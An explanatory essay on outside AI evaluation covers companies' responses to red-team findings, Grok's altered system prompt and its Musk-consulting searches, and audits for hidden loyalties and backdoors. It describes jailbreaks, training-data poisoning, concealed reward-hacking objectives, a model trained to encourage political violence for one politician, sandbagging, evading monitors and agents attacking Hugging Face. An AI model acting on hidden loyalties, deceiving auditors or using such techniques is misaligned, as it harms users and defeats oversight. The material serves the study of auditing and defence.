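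Suppose the maker of the imaginary chatbot learns of the novelist trick. It could retrain its filter and publish a note crediting the red teamer's report. It could retrain the filter and announce only that the new version is "safer than ever". It could fix the fault and thank the red teamer in a private email, or it could do nothing. The study would count only the first response as adequate and would put the other three in the same category.

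The study also would not count a public rebuttal, because a rebuttal isn't a mitigation. This is a limitation, since evaluators can be wrong. OpenAI stresses in its playbook how much a result depends on how the evaluator sets up the test, and a company might have good reason to think a faulty setup produced a worrying score. If it published a careful explanation and changed nothing, it would have done roughly what a responsible company should do, but the study would still record no adequate response.

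The paper also documents policymakers taking up the findings for 40 of the 211, or 19 percent, but only one case involved binding action. Policymakers can cite a finding or ask a company about it, as Liam Byrne did with Anthropic, without obliging the company to do anything.

*AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*, from the Center for American Progress, reports a similar result on a much smaller scale. Six months after recommending changes in how companies deploy generative AI, the think tank reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none had made the changes. But a company may reject a think tank's advice because it disagrees, so this is weaker evidence of neglect than an unanswered finding about a dangerous fault.

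### Two responses from OpenAI

METR's review of the safety tests for gpt-oss-120b left an unusually clear record of how OpenAI responded. OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations and only partly met the one on danger criteria. Most of the changes were to how OpenAI tested the model, and better tests don't by themselves make a model safer.

OpenAI's response to UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 is harder to judge. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that after AISI's red teamers defeated the model's cyber safeguards, AISI was unable to test whether the final configuration worked. The article concludes that "all we have to rely on is OpenAI's word."

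A new safeguard could count as a response in the Belfer study if OpenAI documented it and credited AISI, without any outsider confirming that it worked. Some of the 25 findings with an adequate documented response may therefore have led to repairs that failed, and some of the 154 without one may have led to good repairs.

### How many faults companies may have fixed quietly

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on companies' habits of disclosure. If every documented response was a real fix, then

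share of findings with a documented response = share fixed × share of fixes that the company documented and attributed.

Companies documented and attributed fixes for 14 percent of the faults that outsiders found. If they did so for every fix, they fixed only that 14 percent. If they did so for half of their fixes, they fixed 28 percent of the faults, and if for a quarter, 56 percent. If they did so for about one fix in seven, they fixed nearly all the faults. The public record alone can't show which of these is closest to the truth.

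Developers probably leave many fixes undocumented. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) draws on 186 reports that developers issued with their models, 183 evaluations published after release, and interviews with developers. Those interviewed said that some disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or a rule requires them. The study concerned social effects such as bias and environmental impact, but a busy safety team could easily give a note about an old jailbreak the same low priority.

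Companies that build AI agents disclose even less. Leon Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and found that developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of them and no data from third-party tests for 23, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Developers had published agent-specific safety documents for only four. When a company publishes almost nothing about a product's safety, the lack of a note about a particular fix is weak evidence that the company didn't make it.

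Companies are most likely to fix a fault privately when an evaluator reports it before release, as happened after some American and British government tests. In other cases the finding may never become public. METR ran its early pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* adds that nobody formally expected the tests to inform release decisions. A study of published reports misses any finding kept confidential under such an agreement, along with whatever the developer did about it.

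A developer may also fail to respond because nobody told it about the flaw. Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) that many researchers don't report the flaws they discover, or report them to only one of the companies affected. The findings in the Belfer study were all public, but publishing a paper isn't the same as reporting a flaw to the team that could fix it. A developer can more plausibly say it wasn't told about a flaw described in an academic preprint than about one found by AISI, which deals with developers directly.

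The requirement for attribution probably excludes many real improvements. Developers constantly retrain their models and adjust their filters, and one change may address several outside and internal findings. Companies may also worry that crediting a finding will draw attention to the attack or help a plaintiff prove that they knew about the danger. These are reasons to withhold the details, but not to hide that a repair took place. After fixing a security flaw, software companies routinely publish a notice that names the fixed version and the person who found the flaw.

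New models also complicate the count. When a company replaces a faulty version of its chatbot with a better one, the fault may disappear without anyone recording it, or it may survive in the new version. The lack of a documented response does little harm in the first case but could be serious in the second. Findings from the summer of 2026 also complicate the count, because companies had at most a few months to respond to them before the study appeared.

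### How much depends on the authors' judgement

Casper and his co-authors had to decide which findings posed a significant risk and which responses were proportionate. Criteria set in advance help with the first decision, though people can still disagree about how to apply them. Proportionality is harder to judge because developers often don't explain what test result would make them change a model or delay its release. If a company warns users about a jailbreak but doesn't change the model, readers may disagree sharply about whether that is enough.

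Casper has also co-written several papers calling for outsiders to have deeper access to AI models, including the January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues. It would therefore be worthwhile for someone with different views to go through the same 211 findings, although Casper's views don't make the classifications wrong.

Moderate errors of judgement wouldn't change the main result much. If the authors had wrongly dismissed 20 adequate responses, 134 of the 179 findings, or 75 percent, would still lack an adequate response. The counting method may matter more. Several findings can concern the same model or the same underlying weakness, so one decision not to retrain a model could leave several findings unanswered. A minor jailbreak that just met the criteria also counts as much toward the 86 percent as a serious one.

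The study can largely rule out that its authors' judgement alone explains the missing responses, but it can't rule out the other possible explanations. Developers may have fixed faults privately, which the study would miss because it uses only public evidence. They may also have made fixes without attribution, which the study counts as inadequate by definition. Its totals don't show how many faults disappeared when newer models replaced the old ones. The study does provide good evidence that developers don't regularly publish a traceable response to serious findings. Its conclusion, that there is "limited public evidence" of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify, is suitably cautious.

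That is still a serious failure of accountability, because a customer who reads about the novelist trick can't tell whether the chatbot she uses today has the same fault.

### Looking for repairs by testing again

Outsiders can sometimes detect an unannounced fix by repeating the original test. UK AISI considers repeat evaluations essential for tracking safeguards over time. If the novelist trick used to work and now fails 100 times in a row, the red teamer can be fairly confident that it works in fewer than 3 percent of attempts. At a 3 percent success rate, the chance of 100 straight failures would be only about 5 percent (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

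She still wouldn't know why the trick stopped working. The company might have retrained the model, or added a filter that blocks the word "novelist". She could test variations, such as posing as a screenwriter, but the company might suspend her account for trying. If the original fault was in an internal model or in a version without safeguards, she couldn't test it again without the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often update their systems without giving third parties the access to reassess the risks.

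A systematic follow-up would be more informative than another search for company announcements. Researchers could rerun every test behind the 154 findings that the public versions allow, then sort the faults into those that are gone, those that remain and those only the developer can check. The size of the last group would show how much of the problem comes from lack of access.

### Four powers that AI evaluators lack

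Evaluators in other industries don't have to guess as much about whether companies will act on their findings. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation organizations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that companies might respond more consistently if there were formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Some American regulators have powers of this kind.

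| Power | Example from another industry | Position of outside AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Compel access | Federal inspectors have a legal right to enter food and drug factories | They need the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public |
| Require a reply | The nuclear regulator can make a plant explain in writing what it has corrected, what it will correct and by when | A developer can ignore their findings |
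| Order a repair | The road safety regulator can order a carmaker to recall a defective car | They can only make recommendations |
| Check the repair | Bank examiners can return to see whether a bank has corrected its problems | They can retest public models, but need an invitation to test anything else |

Developers' own promises are loose enough to let them refuse access. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Under the EU's code of practice, too, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define.

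The comparison is a little unfair to AI evaluators because it measures private organizations such as METR against government regulators. Private inspectors in other industries usually can't order repairs either. An auditor who finds false figures in a company's books can't fine it, but listed companies must publish audited accounts, so an auditor's refusal to approve them can cause serious trouble with regulators and investors. An AI evaluator could have similar influence without enforcement powers if a developer needed its approval to release a model, or if a regulator had to act on its reports.

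The European Commission has had several of these powers since August 2026. A US federal bill described in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or deployment of AI. It would also require the largest developers to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill would block state laws on third-party auditing, and so could displace the Illinois audit requirement.

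The power to suspend a model may be more useful than the power to order a repair. A carmaker can replace a faulty airbag, but nobody knows how to make a chatbot resist every jailbreak, so a developer might be unable to obey an order to do so. It could obey an order to restrict the model to vetted customers, or to keep it off the market until its safeguards improved. A government could do great harm by misusing this power, for example to punish a company that had angered the president. Requiring the regulator to publish its evidence and allowing a quick appeal to a court would reduce that danger.

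A duty to reply would be much easier to introduce. The developer could accept a finding and describe the fix, or reject it and explain why. Even a rejection would be better than silence, because the evaluator could respond to the explanation and other experts could judge who was right.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how such a system could work with licensed verifiers. After an adverse finding, the company would document what it had done and why, and send this to the verifier and the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then test the model again in the settings where people use it, to check that the correction worked and hadn't caused related problems. For the imaginary chatbot, the verifier could try the screenwriter version of the trick and check that the new filter didn't block a doctor asking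 how to treat poisoning.

The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the verifier had tested, the overall result and its limitations. Charnock and colleagues would also let outsiders see an evaluator's findings and the developer's response. Researchers could then check what a company had done about each fault without searching its announcements for a fix it may never have mentioned.

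## Whose interests a model serves: Grok and the search for hidden loyalties

A chatbot can meet every commitment in its maker's safety framework and still favour its owner. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, embarrassed the company in this way twice in 2025. In May somebody changed Grok's instructions so that it pushed a political claim, and in July users found that a new version looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions.

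### The instructions somebody changed in May

A system prompt is text, usually hidden from users, that a developer places before every conversation to steer the model. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that somebody altered the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X early on 14 May. Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa without citing any research. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI acknowledged that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and said it violated company policy.

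xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It already had a review process, but whoever made the change had got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had blamed an unauthorized change in February too, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

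The May change was clumsy enough for anyone to notice. If the new instruction had been to describe Musk's companies a little more warmly than their competitors, no single answer would have looked strange. A user would have needed many comparisons to find the pattern.

### How users caught Grok 4 consulting Musk

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, people on X had noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views when they asked for its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk, as MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports.

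Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, bought a month's subscription to Grok for $22.50 to test it. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It collected 10 web pages and 19 posts, and answered "Israel".

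Other users got similar results on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. But when asked for the best type of mango, Grok didn't search for Musk's views, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Its behaviour varied even on contested subjects. When one user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides.

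The system prompt, the most obvious possible cause, did not appear to explain the behavior. Grok readily repeated the prompt to Willison, and it contained an instruction to find sources representing all sides but no mention of Musk. Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought this was probably unintended.

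On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to answer from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

Outsiders can't confirm this explanation because it depends on how xAI trained the model. But it fits the evidence, since a company that secretly wanted Grok to repeat Musk's opinions would probably not have let it display the searches. xAI also publicly documented its fix within a week of the release, a better response than most findings in the Belfer Center study received. The fix was shallow, though, because a line in a prompt doesn't change what a model learned in training.

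Willison needed nobody's permission to do this work or publish it, but he needed to see what Grok was doing. He told the Associated Press that users could "watch it literally do a search" for what Musk had said (Willison, 2025). Without that display of its searches, he would have had only the answer "Israel", which a model could have reached in many ways.

The searches were also better evidence than the reasoning Grok wrote out beside them. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models reached those decisions. The searches for Musk's posts, however, were actions the system took, and the lists of results show what it retrieved.

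### An election test without a view of the instructions

Outsiders had less information to work with when they tested Grok again before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and demanded one name each time. Grok recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 percent.

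OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, with a prompt that insisted on a recommendation, and that the ChatGPT app refuses to tell people how to vote. That is a reasonable objection to treating the percentages as a measure of what voters hear. But Parikh then used simple jailbreaks to get recommendations from the consumer apps, and they largely matched the earlier ones. He was more concerned about indirect questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, where the same leaning could influence a user who never asks whom to vote for.

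Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) also reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. Its leaning therefore probably depended a good deal on what it searched for and which sources it used, some of them conservative. The article adds that some requests to Grok carried extra instructions that the researchers couldn't see. These may have been routine technical text, but the researchers had no way to check.

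GPT-6.1 Sol leaned even further in the other direction, so a lopsided result alone is poor evidence that an owner arranged it. A model can pick up a political leaning from its training data or sources without anyone planning it. An outsider would need evidence from inside the company to show that somebody planned it.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Someone who wants to control a model for his own benefit can use subtler methods than a slanted prompt. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes three forms of tampering that make a model work for an attacker. Suppose the chief executive of the company behind the imaginary chatbot has political ambitions.

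| Form of tampering | What the chatbot might do | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | Describe his party more kindly in most political answers | A difference between its answers about the two parties |
| Backdoor | Write insecure code whenever a file contains a certain phrase | The phrase, if she can guess it or find it in the training data |
| Secret loyalty | Watch for chances to help him and choose its own methods | Any of a great many possible actions, with no fixed trigger |

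Banerjee and Aarne worry least about bias because ordinary tests can find it fairly easily. The Convovo study supports their reasoning, since a few hundred questions were enough to show which way two models leaned.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines the most serious form more strictly. Somebody must have intentionally made the model advance a particular actor's interests, and operators, auditors and users must not know. The actor, whom researchers call the principal, might be a person, a company or a state. If xAI's explanation is correct, Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions don't qualify, because nobody intended them.

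Secrecy matters because the public can deal with open favouritism in other ways. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to restrain a loyalty that a developer has documented. If the chatbot's published rules required it to support the chief executive, customers could buy another product and journalists could ask him about the rule.

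### The argument in AI-Enabled Coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made secret loyalties part of a larger argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), about how a small group could use AI to seize power. The part that concerns loyalties depends on four premises:

1. AI systems will do work for which anyone seizing power used to need willing people.
2. Somebody with access to a model's training can make it loyal to him.
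3. The loyalty can stay hidden until the model is widely in use.
4. The model can then do enough for him before anyone stops it.

Coups can fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate. Loyal AI systems would remove that obstacle. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* points out that frontier models already serve military personnel on classified networks, support targeting, and write and review much software. But people still work alongside the models in these settings and can refuse to cooperate. Whether AI removes the obstacle therefore depends on how much authority institutions hand over to it, and they could decide to hand over less than the argument predicts.

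There is better evidence that someone can make a model loyal to them. Banerjee and Aarne describe how in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for training. The resulting model, DeepSeek R1, had a backdoor that let users get past its safeguards. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes.

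A loyalty is harder to plant than a backdoor, and it may not turn out as the attacker intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, imagines an attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's positions on sanctions and nuclear policy. The model might learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would expose the scheme. Later training might also erase the loyalty, so an attacker who plants it nine months into a year of training has to make it survive the remaining three. The essay argues that unwanted side effects probably won't be much of an obstacle, because recent experiments have produced loyalties that worked as planned.

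The third premise, that the loyalty can stay hidden, is more disputed. A human sleeper agent can think in private, but a developer can read much of a model's written reasoning and can deny the model any private channel. The essay compares this to keeping a spy permanently attached to a brain scanner. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns, however, that an attacker inside the company could tamper with the monitor too, and cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter.

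The fourth premise depends largely on when AI can do AI research. A secretly loyal model that trains its own successors could pass the loyalty on without further help from the attacker, so its best plan would be to behave well and wait. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data* predicts that such attacks will become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at this research. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that the wait may not be long.

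One way to stop such a model would be to have other companies' models check its work, since the same person is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. This fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can follow what its model is doing. The essay's author thinks this is more likely than not.

The essay also proposes monitoring the messages that employees send to AI research systems, because an attacker would probably have to instruct one of these systems. This would be a good defence against a junior researcher, but the essay's main concerns include senior executives, who it says can bypass monitoring. A security team that reports to the chief executive is badly placed to investigate whether the company's model is loyal to him, so someone outside his control would need to see the records.

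The argument justifies developing tests now, but it doesn't show that anyone has put such a loyalty into a publicly used model. A coup could succeed this way only if all four of the argument's premises held.

### What auditors found when researchers hid something

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the aim of reward hacking, which means getting high marks from a grader without doing what the grader is supposed to reward. They then trained it to conceal that aim.

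Four teams with different kinds of access investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model about its aims never worked under realistic conditions. A method that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts could recover the aim.

Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's next message instead of answering a question, a technique that doesn't require looking inside the model. A model that has learned to withhold information in its answers may reveal it when it writes as the user.

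Four teams and a single model are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. People also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by building 56 models and having an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examine them, since it could start afresh every time.

Each of the 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, planted by one of two training methods and concealed by one of two others. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

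| What the AI investigator could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having it write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods. The tool meant to make models more honest did harm, because it often led them to claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those.

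Tools that looked inside the models helped the investigator in some cases. It found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 audits when it used ordinary chat, but in 14 of 16 when it used a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. None of the internal tools helped it find the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write users' messages did help, because the model invented users who claimed to work for Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue.

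Results were worst for models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger concealment training. The average success rate for these models was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their models most resemble a future frontier model with hidden behaviour, so the 58 percent figure could be far too high.

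### A model with one secret favourite

Lamerton and Roger tested a loyalty much closer to the one that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. They trained small and medium-sized versions of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to favour one politician. If a user revealed extreme views, and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to do so, even through political violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

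The training set contained about 60,000 invented conversations. Some demonstrated the loyalty. In others, the user had different views or would have helped another politician, and the model refused, which taught it when not to show the loyalty. The main versions showed their loyalty in about 70 percent of the conversations that should have triggered it, and acted for the wrong politician in at most one of 100. A version trained without the refusals made that mistake in 19 of 100, so an attacker can apparently use refusals to correct a loyalty that spreads too widely.

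The auditors used only black-box methods, with increasing amounts of inside information. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, asking the main versions of the model directly exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of attempts.

An auditor can try repeatedly, and at 10 percent per attempt, 29 independent attempts give her about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. But Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on a mixture of the poisoned conversations and many more harmless ones. On these models, the same methods exposed the loyalty in only two of 450 attempts, even with the name.

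*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that auditors can list the likely principals and test for each one. It counts about 25 high-priority names, such as the leaders of hostile states and AI companies, and up to 2,000 company insiders. But many different situations could trigger a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger used 20 automated conversations for each combination of name and situation. At that rate, testing 100 situations would take 50,000 conversations for 25 names and 4 million for 2,000 names. A rich company or a government could afford to test the shorter list, but it would miss a loyalty triggered only by a situation outside those 100.

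### Whether deeper access decides the result

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. *AuditBench* seems to contradict the need for white-box access, since its black-box tools did better than those that used the model's internals.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because an auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool. The only thing she may lose is time spent on misleading results. The three best tools in *AuditBench* also required more than an ordinary chat window, where a user can't dictate the chatbot's first words or make it write the user's side of the conversation. Public users of Grok or ChatGPT would mostly be working at the 35.5 percent level.

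The investigator also used its tools badly. In two thirds of the audits where it could have the model continue raw text, it never tried. In another case, an internal tool pointed to competitive programming, which was directly related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. A more capable investigator might do much better with the same access.

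There is also evidence that auditors need deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a separate audit, by Taylor and others, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Even *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which defends black-box testing, leaves open when auditors need more. On the present evidence, access limits what an auditor can find, and her methods determine how much of that she finds.

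### Why testing alone can miss a rare trigger

Even a skilled auditor has trouble finding a rare trigger by trying prompts. Suppose that the imaginary chatbot misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, and that the trigger occurs in a share *p* of the prompts from which the auditor draws her tests. Each test misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so her chance of finding it at least once is

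1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *p*, the chance that a given prompt contains the trigger, is one in a million. A tester who runs 100,000 tests has a 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5 percent, chance of hitting it at least once. To have a 95 percent chance, she needs about 3 million tests. But if the public sends the chatbot 100 million similar prompts a day, the trigger will come up about 100 times daily.

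The calculation optimistically assumes that the chatbot misbehaves whenever it meets the trigger and that the auditor recognizes the misbehaviour. If the chatbot acts on only 70 percent of triggers, like the models that Lamerton and Roger trained, she needs about 4.3 million tests. If the trigger is a password of 12 random lower-case letters, she has almost no chance of guessing it, because there are about 95 million billion possibilities.

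More tests may not help if they resemble each other. An auditor who sends 3 million questions about cooking learns almost nothing about how the chatbot treats a general who asks for advice on a disputed election. She can do far better than chance by choosing tests where the suspected principal has something to gain, but her result then depends on how well she has guessed who the principal is and what he wants.

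### Reading the training data

An auditor who can read the training data doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the data is finite and software can search all of it.

Lamerton and Roger randomly sampled 100 conversations from each training set and had an AI model rate how worrying they were. When 12.5 percent of the training data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 percent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are small, but a single suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation, whereas black-box tests that didn't use the politician's name had found nothing.

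Poisoned documents would be harder to find in a real training set. If 250 were hidden among a billion documents, a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000 would produce about 100,000 false alarms. An attacker can also write training data that looks harmless. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes methods that pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it, or that split the poisoned data between stages of training so that each stage looks harmless.

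Auditors therefore also need records of where the data came from and who changed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping these, along with tamper-proof logs of who used the training systems. A document that looks innocent may look suspicious if an executive added it late at night without the usual approval. Few outsiders can see this material, though OpenAI has promised Apollo some of it.

### Looking for a loyalty inside the model

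Auditors can also try to get around the trigger problem by inspecting a model's internal computations. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors who understood these computations could gather evidence that a fault doesn't exist, instead of only failing to find one.

One example is a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A tester could spend weeks comparing the answers it gives liberals and conservatives and still not be sure whether it does this. But if its internal activity contained no information about a user's politics, it could not tailor its answers to them.

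That approach is harder to apply to a loyalty. Any good chatbot needs some internal representation of Elon Musk, so finding one in Grok wouldn't show that Grok is loyal to him. The auditor has to show that the model treats him differently from comparable people when it selects its actions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes this as a well-defined target but warns that a loyalty with a narrow trigger may leave little trace. Lamerton and Roger didn't try white-box methods, but they cite research in which a simple measurement of internal activity detected models with planted backdoors. It is unclear whether that measurement would work on a model trained to defeat it.

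Auditors can also wrongly conclude that a model has a hidden loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor was given both the politician and the trigger, it drew apparently loyal answers from the smallest Qwen model in 70 percent of conversations before anyone had trained a loyalty into it. The auditor's extreme prompts had produced those answers. Repeating the tests with other politicians' names helps, because a model with no hidden loyalty should treat them all about equally.

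If an audit of the imaginary chatbot finds nothing, the chatbot may have no hidden loyalty, the auditor may have left the right name off her list, or the chatbot may have recognized the test. She can narrow down these explanations by combining behavioural tests with checks of the training data and the model's internals, and by reporting how often the same methods find a deliberately planted loyalty. If they find it in only 22 percent of trials, a clean result is weak evidence that the chatbot has no hidden loyalty.

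A clean result also applies only to the version and instructions the auditor tested. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 didn't need to retrain the model. An audit of its weights and training data on 13 May could not have found the instruction that caused the trouble, because someone added it the next morning.

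## Whether outside scrutiny limits concentrated power

In May 2025 somebody inside xAI could change overnight what Grok told people on X. Supporters of outside scrutiny hope that companies with this much control will use it more carefully if others can see what they are doing. Their argument goes like this:

1. A few companies control the most capable AI systems and know more than anyone else about what those systems do.
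2. Outsiders with enough access can reduce that advantage in knowledge.
3. When the outsiders publish their findings, courts, legislators, customers and the companies' own staff can act on them.
4. Scrutiny therefore restrains the companies.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if enough of these people act and the companies can't block or reverse what they do.

### How well the premises hold up

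*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) supports the claim about control. It draws on more than two dozen sources, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

The claim about knowledge is weaker. According to the same sources, the companies have found these models difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. OpenAI didn't realize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. A company can make every decision about a model without understanding it well, which makes outsiders more useful because they may discover things that the company doesn't know either.

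Outsiders can learn a lot if a company lets them. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. The public will learn less, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Outside reviewers can challenge a company's reasoning even with modest access. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

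Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. The article also describes research by Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, which found that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator working through an employee's account might get slightly more cautious answers than the public does.

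Some evidence suggests that people respond to what outsiders publish. NPR reported that METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models led to calls for new regulation. But companies have many chances to intervene before a call for regulation becomes a rule. In May 2026, Trump cancelled an executive order on AI safety hours before the signing ceremony. According to the newsletter X-Risk Daily (2026), he did so after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks intervened.

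The companies' staff may have had more effect than outside testers. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, presents Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators as a response to the calls for government action that followed.

Employees can also lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety in the autumn of 2026. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, future evaluators lost a contact who knew how that investigation had worked.

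Customers have less influence, since companies had documented no adequate response to 86 percent of the serious findings in the Belfer Center study.

The premises are roughly true, but they support a weaker conclusion. Publicity has helped persuade companies to let evaluators in and explain some of their decisions. The companies still make those decisions, and most of the people who could overrule them haven't tried.

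### Whether testing gives companies unearned legitimacy

Some critics think outside testing can strengthen a company by making its decisions look responsible. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied six red-teaming exercises on models including Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

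They explain this partly by who does the testing. A company's own red team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release. An outside team is freer to recommend a block but usually can't enforce it. They conclude that public talk of red teaming did more to "assuage regulators and other concerned parties" than to offer a concrete solution, and that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

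Six cases are a small sample, and the researchers found them by searching for published reports. A company that quietly abandoned a model after a bad result probably wouldn't have published a report. In a more recent case of delay, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But OpenAI made that decision itself, so the case doesn't show that an outside team can stop a release.

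The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues more broadly that audits can entrench the industry's power by drawing attention away from structural remedies, such as limits on what companies may build or own. On this view, even a well-run audit of the imaginary chatbot does harm if legislators treat a good result as a reason not to impose such limits on its maker.

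Companies may welcome that effect. Ough suggests that Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators could last because it "might keep legislators off the labs' backs".

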